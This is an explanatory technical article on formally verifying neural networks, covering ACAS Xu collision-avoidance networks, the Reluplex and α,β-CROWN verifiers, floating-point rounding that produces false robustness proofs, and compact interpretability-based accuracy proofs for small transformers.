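ACAS Xu uses seven quantities: the distance ρ and angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading ψ, the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft, the time τ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), weak left or right (a turn of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or right (3 degrees per second).

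Engineers calculated the scores by dynamic programming and stored them in a table. Even after they removed entries to shrink it by a factor of 180, the table had 120 million states and took up more than 2 gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) estimated that older certified aircraft computers could hold about 120 megabytes.

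A network was trained to reproduce the table's scores. With ordinary squared error, it matched the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time, because the best and second-best scores are often close. A loss with a higher penalty for errors that could change the ranking raised this to 90–94%. The network took up 2.4 megabytes and gave a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of states, or about 2.4 million.

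It was also fifty times slower than the table, so the researchers divided the work among 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each network in the version that others later verified has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, five outputs and 13,305 weights.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the networks led to about as many near-collisions as the table (1.45 per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47), but they reversed the direction of their advice slightly more often. Julian and colleagues point out that simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

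The overall error rate also doesn't show where the networks and tables differ. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks matched 92–99% of the COC advisories but only 57–70% of the turns. Some of this gap may come from a difference between versions. The tables in this comparison have almost 90 million states for each previous advisory, far more than the table Julian and colleagues describe.

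### Two properties as formulas

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) specified ten properties that the networks should have and built a tool to prove or refute them. These networks select the advisory with the lowest score. Below, y is a score, distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second.

Property φ3 is that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise COC:

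```
1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800,  −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,  ψ ≥ 3.10,
v_own ≥ 980,  v_int ≥ 960
    ⇒  y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR)
```

Property φ5 is that if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn:

```
250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400,  0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4,  −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005,
100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400,  0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400
    ⇒  y_SR < min(y_COC, y_WL, y_WR, y_SL)
```

The inputs are real numbers, so nobody can test them all. A verifier instead searches for a counterexample and proves the property if it can show that none exists.

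### How Reluplex works

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the method:

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), for x from −1 to 3

Its output y is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, and then falls. To prove that y stays below 1.2, the verifier looks for an x with y ≥ 1.2.

Each ReLU is either *active*, when it passes its input on unchanged, or *inactive*, when it outputs 0. Once we choose a state for each ReLU, only linear equations and inequalities remain:

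| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Possible x | y | Highest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 1 to 3 | 2 − x | 1 |
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| inactive | active | none | | |
| inactive | inactive | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the four cases reaches 1.2, so the property holds. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can settle each case quickly. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which makes 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

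Reluplex puts off the choices for as long as it can. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to be wrong for the input. Suppose the question is whether y can reach 0.9. The search starts with x = 0 and both ReLU outputs at 0. Since y is too low, Reluplex raises the output of the first ReLU to 0.9. That output no longer matches its input, so Reluplex raises x to 0.9 as well. The second ReLU now has the input −0.1 and the output 0, which is correct. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found the solution x = 0.9 without splitting the problem into cases.

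If the question is whether y can reach 1.2, the same repairs lead to x = 1.2. The second ReLU should now output 0.2, but correcting it lowers y to 0.8. To bring y back to 1.2, x has to rise to 1.6, and then the second ReLU should output 0.6. The repairs keep undoing each other. After a set number of repairs (five in the experiments), Reluplex splits on the ReLU that keeps needing them.

If the second ReLU is inactive, x is at most 1, so the first ReLU outputs at most 1 and y cannot reach 1.2. If the second ReLU is active, x is at least 1, so the first ReLU must also be active and y = 2 − x is at most 1. Splitting on one ReLU is therefore enough to settle the question. In the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs determined the state of all the others.

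Some of their results:

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Hours for settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1: if the intruder is far away and much slower, the COC score is below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| φ2: under the same conditions, COC is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| φ3: no COC if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
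| φ5: strong right if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| φ7: no strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | timed out | |
| φ8: after "weak left", only "weak left" or COC if vertical separation is large | 1 | violated | 11 |

The counterexample to φ8 exposed a real fault, since the network disagreed with the table on that input, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. The 35 violations of φ2 turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and φ2 made no exception for this.

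Reluplex did its own calculations in floating-point arithmetic to save time, so a rounding error could in principle invalidate one of these proofs.

### Bounds and branching

Many current verifiers calculate bounds on each neuron's value. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

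The simplest bounds are intervals. In the small network above, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 3, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 2, so y is at most 3 − 2·0 = 3. This bound is above the true maximum of 1 because it combines the value of the first ReLU at x = 3 with a value that the second ReLU has only when x is at most 1.

Linear bounds avoid some of this error because they keep track of x. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then for any α between 0 and 1,

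αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper bound is the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For the small network it gives ReLU(x) ≤ 0.75(x + 1). With the lower bound for the second ReLU, we get

y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − 2α(x − 1)

With α = 0 the right-hand side can still be as high as 3. With α = 0.375 the terms in x cancel, leaving y ≤ 1.5. α,β-CROWN uses gradients to find good values of α. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only loosens the bound.

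A bound of 1.5 doesn't prove that y stays below 1.2, so the verifier branches on the first ReLU. If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs are inactive and y = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs exactly x, and α = 0.5 gives

y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1

This completes the proof. In a larger network, the verifier branches again wherever the bound is still too loose, and a graphics processor can calculate the bounds for many branches at once.

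### Checkable in principle

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property in the class it handles. The abstract version of Reluplex, with exact arithmetic, is both sound and complete.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the underlying problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a given ReLU network has an input for which the inputs and outputs satisfy given linear constraints. It is easy to check a proposed input by running the network. Finding one can be very hard, because a ReLU network can encode logic puzzles. Let p, q and r be 0 for false and 1 for true. The expression

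1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

is 1 if at least one of them is true, and 0 otherwise. A network can calculate n such clauses and add up the results, and the sum is n only if every clause is true. (A few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every problem of this kind, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

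Programs in general are harder to verify. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, and Rice extended this in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Both results depend on programs that can run for an unlimited time and use unlimited memory. A network with fixed weights always performs the same finite list of operations, so a complete verifier will eventually prove or disprove any linear property of a ReLU network. Properties of the Luhn function are also decidable, because its loop always makes sixteen passes.

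In practice, the time a proof takes depends on the size of the input region as well as the number of weights. For one input to one ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues proved that no change of up to δ in each input value could alter the advisory. The proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1. Over a small region, most ReLUs stay in one state, which leaves few cases to consider.

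### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues report on thirteen verifiers from eleven teams, up from eight teams a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 benchmarks contain 3,618 questions about networks with about 100 to 138 million parameters. The questions about the largest network, an image classifier, range from changes to a single pixel to small changes to all 150,528 input values. ACAS Xu accounts for 186 questions, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Reluplex needed hours for some of them.

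Two of the networks are learned indexes. The questions are whether the predicted position stays within a given range for every key in an interval, including absent keys, which the errors recorded on stored keys do not cover.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Some wrong answers are harder to detect than others. A tool that reports a property as false must supply a counterexample, which the organizers check by running the network. They have no similar check when a tool reports that it has proved a property, so a mistake is found only if another tool produces a counterexample.

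For this reason, some benchmarks consist of questions whose answers their designers know in advance. One encodes 100 random logic formulas as networks, half of which have a solution. Another contains planted counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find.

Such tests are useful because verifiers have bugs, like other software. A last-minute bug caused one entry to submit invalid counterexamples. Another tool, SobolBox, can report a property as true after only sampling the network's outputs, and according to its own description, these verdicts are unsound. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, did most of the work on the second-place entry, Vibecheck, over two months. A high score in these tests is evidence that a verifier is reliable, but it doesn't prove that the verifier is sound.

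### What the proved properties cover

The precondition of φ3 covers about one part in 40 million of an ACAS Xu network's input range by volume, and the precondition of φ5 covers about six parts in a billion. These regions are more important than their size suggests because they represent dangerous situations, but the proofs don't cover any states outside them. Only φ7 in the table above covers a network's whole input range, and Reluplex neither proved nor disproved it.

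The proofs also concern single advisories. Whether an aircraft that follows the advisories will avoid a collision depends on how both aircraft move over time, and Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

Equality with the table is a much stronger requirement, and one can check it without a verifier by running the network on every state. Julian and colleagues measured 0.6 milliseconds per run for their large network, so running it on all 120 million states would take about 20 hours. They compared the network with the whole table and found that the advisories differ in 2.02% of states, so the two are not equal. The smaller networks can satisfy φ3 everywhere in its region and still differ from the table in many other states.

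One could argue that the specification should consist of safety properties and that the table is only a source of training data. The table is itself an approximation, and between its entries it uses the nearest one. In some encounters the network avoided a near-collision and the table did not, which Julian and colleagues credit to the network's smoother interpolation.

Boniol and colleagues raise the same question after checking the ten properties on the tables and reporting that several fail. But φ1 and φ2 are about scores, which their representation of the tables does not store, so they must have checked a different version of these two. The remaining failures, of φ5 and φ7, occur only for previous advisories on which Katz and colleagues had not tested those properties. In the cases they did test, the tables satisfy all of φ3 to φ10, including φ7, which Reluplex could neither prove nor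 disprove, and φ8, which the network violates. So the evidence that the tables break properties proved for the networks is weaker than it first appears.

Boniol and colleagues also showed that an exact replacement can be small. They converted the tables into *binary decision diagrams*, which apply a series of yes/no tests to the bits of a state and share any parts that lead to the same answers. The five diagrams take up about 12 megabytes and give the same advisory as the tables in every state. The 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes, but both are far below the 120-megabyte limit. Memory is therefore no longer a reason to accept an approximation for a single intruder, but the diagrams store only the winning advisory, and ACAS Xu needs the scores to combine its advice when there are several intruders.

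### Training towards a property

If a network violates a property, one can train it on the property directly. A *differentiable logic* translates a logical statement into a loss. In a widely used one called DL2, the statement a ≤ b becomes

max(0, a − b)

The loss is zero if the statement is true and otherwise measures how far it is from being true. For "A and B", DL2 adds the losses for A and B.

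Ignoring ties, φ3 requires m ≤ y_COC, where m is the lowest of the other four scores. If m is 0.31 and y_COC is 0.29, the loss is 0.02, and gradient descent will raise y_COC or lower m. Once y_COC is above m, the loss is zero and no longer affects the weights.

*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) calls such a translation *adequate* if a low loss guarantees that the network satisfies the specification and satisfying the specification guarantees a low loss. Cross-entropy fails the second condition, since an exact program can have a high loss. In an example of another logic, from *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), the requirement that two outputs differ by at most δ becomes δ minus their difference, which also measures the margin by which the requirement holds. According to *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*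 (2025), no differentiable logic can have all the properties one would want.

Training calculates the loss only at particular inputs, whichever logic is used. A loss of zero at a million points in the region of φ3 proves the property at those points, but the network could still violate it between them. Developers often use gradients to search the region for the worst input instead of sampling at random, which finds more violations but can still miss some.

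*Certified training* computes the loss from bounds over a whole region instead of outputs at single points. In the small network above, interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 3, so the loss for the requirement y ≤ 1.2 is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, even though the network already meets the requirement everywhere. Training then changes the weights to tighten the bound. If the loss reaches zero, the bound proves the property for the whole region. However, the network has to be easy to bound as well as correct, which usually lowers its accuracy.

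Most work of this kind is on images, where the property is that no small change to the pixels alters the classification. Ladner and colleagues give recent results for two data sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and TinyImageNet with 200. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved, within 1,000 seconds per image, that no change up to the stated limit alters the classification.

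| Data set | Largest change per colour value (out of 255) | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

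Each certificate is a proof about one image and all its slightly altered copies. The percentages are test results on 10,000 images, and nobody has proved that they hold for new images.

The verifier settled 95% of the 60,000 questions, but enough timed out to affect comparisons. For changes of up to 2, the wide CIFAR-10 network has the lower certified accuracy. If all the images that timed out were robust, its score would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The results therefore do not show which network is more robust.

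## Networks proved robust that fail in computer arithmetic

The certificates for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet state that a network is *robust* at a given image, which means that its classification stays the same everywhere in a small region around that image. For an input x and a limit ε:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the network gives x′ the same class as x

The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is either the largest change to any one pixel value or the straight-line distance between the two images, depending on the study.

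Such a proof treats every weight and every sum as an exact real number. A computer rounds almost every result, so the network that runs differs slightly from the one in the proof. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, which produced those certificates, among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. A proof can therefore be correct for the real-number network even if the running network's answer changes inside the region.

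### Rounding and the order of addition

In Python, which uses 64-bit numbers, the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 depends on where one starts:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3   gives   0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)   gives   0.6
```

A program that tests whether the sum is greater than 0.6 returns true if it adds from the left and false if it adds from the right. A network similarly ends by comparing its highest score with the others. If the top two scores are almost equal, the order of the additions can determine the class.

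Each addition rounds its result, so the computer returns (a + b)(1 + δ) instead of a + b, where δ is at most a small constant u (*CertiSum*, 2026). For float32, the usual 32-bit format, u is 2^−24, or about 0.00000006. The error is proportional to the intermediate result, which can be much larger than the final one. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) gives the example of adding 10^30, −10^30 and 1. If the computer adds the two large numbers first, they cancel and the total is 1. If it first adds 1 to −10^30, rounding discards the 1 and the total is 0.

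The person who trains a network usually doesn't choose the order of its additions. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the matrix units of a graphics processor add in an order fixed by the chip, and software sets the order above that level based on the shape of the data, the number format and the library version. Some routines add partial results as the processor's threads finish, so two runs on the same machine can differ. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that a server may combine partial sums differently when it processes several requests together than when it processes one alone, so other users' requests can also affect the result.

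### False proofs of robustness

Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to show, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, that rounding leads complete verifiers to produce false proofs. They trained one small network on handwritten digits from the MNIST data set and one on CIFAR-10. They verified the networks with MIPVerify, which turns robustness into an optimization problem for a commercial solver. They ran the networks with five implementations of the convolution layers, all available in the machine-learning library PyTorch.

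For 32 images from each data set, they looked for a version of the image at which MIPVerify only just reported the network robust, and then for a permitted change to that version that altered the running network's answer. They found such a change in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation. Each implementation failed at least once on each data set. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82 failures.

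Other networks have borderline inputs too. The smallest lead of the correct class in the region around an input is positive if the network is robust at that input and negative if it misclassifies the input. This smallest lead changes continuously from one input to another, so for some inputs it must be positive but smaller than the rounding error.

A verifier with looser bounds leaves some slack. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits and for none of the borderline versions. One could also add slack on purpose, for example by proving robustness for ε = 0.1 but claiming it only for ε = 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this approach because no fixed amount of slack is safe for every network. They constructed a network that CROWN also reported as robust but that was not robust when run.

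In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) constructed networks in which one rounding error changes the answer for a whole range of inputs, not just borderline ones. The error occurs in the verifier MIPVerify's calculation but not when the network runs. They tried 8,500 versions with three different solvers inside MIPVerify, and it wrongly reported robustness every time. They also used the method to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier, so that a particular pattern in the image triggers behaviour that the verifier misses. Slightly perturbing the weights defends against this attack, but the researchers expect other attacks to be possible.

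The false results in that study came from rounding inside the verifier. Some verifiers avoid this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that such a verifier can still be wrong about the deployed network. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain the deployed network's output. For the sum of 10^30, −10^30 and 1, a theoretically sound verifier may report lower and upper bounds of 1. A deployed network that adds the numbers in reverse order returns 0, which is outside those bounds.

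The researchers constructed networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of operations in the environment where they run. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable, including well-known ones based on interval bounds. Such a network could pass every test on the developer's computer but misbehave on the customer's.

Murray's results are fairly reassuring for networks that nobody has tampered with. He examined a certifier that he and two colleagues had formally verified, and which avoids rounding by calculating in exact fractions. For three ordinary float32 networks, he found false certificates only for changes of between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the limits people normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search starting from every certified test image found no false certificates.

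He then altered the weights of the same networks so that rounding errors grew while the exact calculation stayed almost the same. The altered MNIST network was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the search proved it wrong on 24 of those it approved. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, it was wrong on at least 370 images, or 7.9% of its certificates. A certifier that analyzes only real-number arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones.

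### Proofs that include rounding

Murray's remedy is to add an allowance for rounding to the proof. His original certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the winning class's lead over a rival can change as the input changes. If the lead at x is m, the class cannot change within ε as long as

m > L·ε

A larger L would not make this safe for the running network, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new check therefore has a separate term E, which bounds the effect of rounding at every input in the region:

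m > L·ε + E

The check is harder to pass, so it certifies fewer images. The table gives the share of test images certified as robust at float32. For the last column, Murray also ran the network at 64-bit precision and used the measurements to tighten E.

| Data set | Real arithmetic | With rounding | With rounding and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
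| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

CIFAR-10 loses more because its inputs are much larger relative to the changes under study. E averaged 1.09 times L·ε on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.08 times for the 62 characters. The network's size does not explain the loss, since the character network has the same architecture and loses only about one point. Rounding caused no loss at 64-bit precision. At 16 bits the method certified no inputs, a serious limitation because many networks now run at 16 bits or fewer.

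ERAN, an older tool that accounts for rounding, loses far more. On the 47-class character set, its share of images both certified and correctly classified fell from 54.54% to 0.69%, even though Murray had set it to undercount the rounding.

Another approach is to verify the network's actual code with tools for ordinary software, which already model floating-point arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran eight such tools on 912 small programs, from single functions to complete networks. On average the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong.

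One of the programs, which computes x / (1 + |x|), shows why the actual code matters. Some networks use this function in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x increases, but in float32 it can. It returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. A learned index that relied on this function to keep its predictions in order could therefore violate the ordering it needs for range queries.

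### Fixing the order

If every machine added the same numbers in the same order, a developer could at least check the calculation that users will run, but fixing the order slows the work. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that it reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20% in one set of rewritten routines. Intel warns that one of the settings its mathematics library needs for repeatable results can more than halve the library's speed.

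An order fixed on one machine may also not hold on another. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes *determinism*, where the same machine always returns the same result, from *reproducibility*, where different kinds of hardware return the same bits. PyTorch's deterministic mode guarantees only determinism, for one release on one platform. Reproducibility is possible too, since *OPEN-1B* provides tools that repeat any step of a language model's initial training on several kinds of processor.

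Repeatable results can still contain rounding errors, and two systems that add terms in different fixed orders can disagree. *CertiSum* describes a way to get the same sum in any order. The computer adds all the terms in a register wide enough to hold the exact sum and rounds once at the end. The result can still differ from the real-number result, because the terms may come from rounded calculations.

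These differences matter only when they are larger than the gap between the scores. In the idealized "clock" network for addition modulo 113, the correct answer scores at least 0.0015 higher than any other, a gap thousands of times float32's relative rounding error. Checking a trained network on all 12,769 input pairs proves it exact only for the arithmetic used in the check. Also recording the smallest gap would help show whether the result holds in other arithmetic.

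### Whole numbers

Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as nothing overflows. Phones and other small devices often run *quantized* networks, whose weights and intermediate values are small integers. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that using 8-bit integers makes results on ARM processors the same whichever routine the software selects. Floating-point networks can also avoid rounding if their numbers are simple enough. For example, the hand-built Luhn network adds only small whole numbers, which float32 represents exactly.

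Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get the same effect with approximate hardware. If all exact sums in a layer are multiples of 0.01 and every implementation's error is less than 0.005, rounding each sum to the nearest multiple of 0.01 removes the error. The most extreme option is a *binarized* network, in which weights and activations can each take only two values. Verification of these networks can be both sound and complete.

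Researchers know less about training robust quantized networks than robust ordinary ones. A quantized network also needs its own verification, since a proof about the original does not cover the quantized copy. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, therefore describe the quantized calculation bit by bit for a solver. For binarized networks, *On integer programming for the binarized neural network verification problem* (2025) presents a method that works forward from the first layer and is strongest at proving robustness, while an earlier method could find counterexamples but never prove that there were none.

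Storing the weights as integers is not enough if the network converts them back before calculating. In the experiments of *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, the only results that varied from run to run on the same hardware came from routines that did this conversion.

### An older argument about proof

Computer scientists argued about the limits of such proofs long before anyone verified a neural network. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, pointed out that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people read its proof, simplify it and use it. They expected program proofs to be so long and dull that nobody would read them. They also argued that the step from what people want to a formal specification can never be formal.

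Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, made an objection closer to the problem with networks. He argued that we can prove what a program does on an abstract machine, which obeys its rules by definition, but no proof can settle whether a physical computer behaves like that machine, because that is an empirical question. Hoare had given a similar warning in 1969. Several verification researchers replied angrily that Fetzer had misrepresented their aims.

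Proof checkers have since addressed much of the complaint about unread proofs, because a small program can check every step. Fetzer's point still stands, but it doesn't show that proofs are useless in practice. The best evidence that they are useful is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed with a machine-checked proof that a compiled program behaves as its source code prescribes. The proof didn't cover some parts of the compiler, including the step that first reads the C text.

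Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs over three years. They also found errors in the unverified parts of CompCert. One group of errors arose because its model of the target processor omitted the 16-bit limit on a field in an instruction. CompCert sometimes produced a number too large for the field, and the next tool in the chain rejected it. They found no wrong code from CompCert's verified middle part in about six years of processor time, although all the other compilers had bugs in that part.

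Similarly, Murray proved the theory behind his certifier in a proof assistant, but the program that applies it is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Errors in that code, or in the assumptions about the hardware, could still produce a false certificate. Ordinary software has the same weakness, as the Luhn function with an 8-bit total showed.

The order of operations is a bigger problem for networks. A C program specifies which numbers to add first, and CompCert preserves that order. Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, doesn't record enough of these details. A library can therefore choose a different order on each machine, and a verifier that works from the file alone has to allow for every order the library might use. Nobody can interpret the weights either, and whoever supplied them may have chosen them to make the rounding errors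 large.

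## Finding the largest number: proving how accurate a trained transformer is

Researchers have worked out how some very small networks compute their answers, and they can use that knowledge to prove how accurate a network is. Such a proof differs from the ones for ACAS Xu, where a property had to hold on every input in a region. An accuracy proof is about a program that is sometimes wrong, and it limits how often. Two claims about such a program are easy to confuse:

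- the network was right on 99% of a random sample of inputs
- the network is right on at least 90% of all inputs

With a sample of 1,000 inputs, the upper claim gives 95% confidence that the true accuracy is at least about 98.3%. The lower claim has a smaller number, but once proved, it is a theorem and needs no confidence level.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for networks that return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The proofs count all 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible sequences equally, so a bound of 90% means at least 15,099,495 right answers. Ordinary code does this task exactly, but the researchers chose it as the simplest setting for testing whether one can prove something about a network's overall behaviour with less work than running the network on every input.

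### How the networks find the maximum

The networks are small *transformers*, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer's central operation is *attention*. The network gives each number in the sequence a score s_i. Softmax then turns the scores into weights w_i, which are proportional to exp(s_i) and add up to 1.

Each number also contributes a list of 64 values, one for each possible answer. The network multiplies each list by the number's weight and adds the results. A *direct path* adds another list that depends only on the last number in the sequence. The network outputs the answer with the highest total.

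Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starts, each on 384,000 random sequences. When run on all 16.8 million possible sequences, the networks had an average accuracy of 99.92%. The researchers then examined the weights to find out how the networks identify the largest number. This kind of analysis is called *mechanistic interpretability*.

They found that a number's score rises by about 1.24 when the number rises by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. Its position in the sequence hardly matters. For the sequence 10, 7, 3, 9, the weights are roughly:

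```
number    10      7       3        9
weight    0.760   0.019   0.0001   0.221
```

The lists mostly copy each number to the output. On average, a number contributes about 22 more to itself as the answer than to any other answer. Here 10 has most of the weight, so the model answers 10. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when the maximum is that small, as it is in 7^4 = 2,401 sequences.

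### From every sequence to a few cases

Each proof uses a program C that reads a network's weights and returns a number. It also includes a mathematical argument that, for any network with this layout, this number is never higher than the true accuracy. A record of C's run on a particular network completes the proof, so the proof's length is roughly the number of operations C performs.

The researchers used their account of the mechanism to design C, but the argument does not depend on the account being right. If a network worked differently, C would return a lower number, which would still be a valid bound.

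The simplest version of C runs the network on every sequence. This takes about 2^47 operations, or 140 trillion, and gives the exact accuracy.

A far shorter proof checks only combinations of three numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. Take the sequence 40, 12, 25, 7. If the network is right on 40, 12, 12, 7 and on 40, 25, 25, 7, it must also be right on the original. To see why, ignore the small effects of position and pick any wrong answer. Let v_i be how much more number i's list gives to that answer than to 40, and let d be the same difference for the direct path. The wrong answer loses to 40 if d + Σ w_i v_i is negative. Multiplying by Σ exp(s_j), which is positive, turns this into

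Σ exp(s_i)·(v_i + d) < 0

Now each number has its own term. Let x be the term for 12, y the term for 25, and B the sum of the terms for 40 and 7. The two checks show that B + 2x < 0 and B + 2y < 0. Averaging these inequalities gives B + x + y < 0, which is the condition for the original sequence.

The full proof also assumes the worst-case order of the numbers. It counts the network as correct on a sequence only if all the simplified versions pass, so it misses some sequences that the network gets right. It needs about 34 million operations and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

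The next group of proofs avoids going through all combinations of three by using how steeply the weights rise. A number four below the maximum gets about 1/140 of the maximum's weight, so its exact value hardly matters. For each maximum and last number, C gives the other numbers the most harmful effect that any number at least a certain gap below the maximum could have. If the right answer still scores highest, C has covered all these sequences at once. Sequences with another number inside the gap count as wrong, which gives up about 6.9% of all sequences in the network the researchers studied most closely.

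These proofs also lose accuracy by taking the worst case separately for different parts of the network, even when those cases cannot occur together. Interval bounds are loose for the same reason. Gross and colleagues recover some of the loss by moving the average of one part into another before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the proved accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

The table gives averages over the 151 networks. Their measured accuracy is 99.92% throughout.

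| What the proof checks | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| combinations of two numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| the same, with simplified attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| the same, with the direct path simplified too | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| the same, with the cheapest error bound for the scores | 2^21 | 28.3% |

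The researchers tried 102 strategies: the first two in the table and 100 variants of the rest. Checking combinations of three instead of every sequence cuts the work by a factor of four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next cut, by a factor of 16, lowers it by 25 points. The strategies in the last three rows save almost no work at this size, but the work for the parts they simplify grows more slowly as networks get larger.

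The shorter proofs are more useful for longer sequences, which have too many cases to run them all. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks to test this. For sequences of five or more numbers, the measured accuracies are estimates from samples.

| Numbers in the sequence | Operations to run every sequence | Measured accuracy | Proved, combinations of three | Proved, combinations of two |
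|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2^47 | 99.92% | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 2^54 | 99.90% | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 2^86 | 99.88% | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 2^148 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 56.1% |

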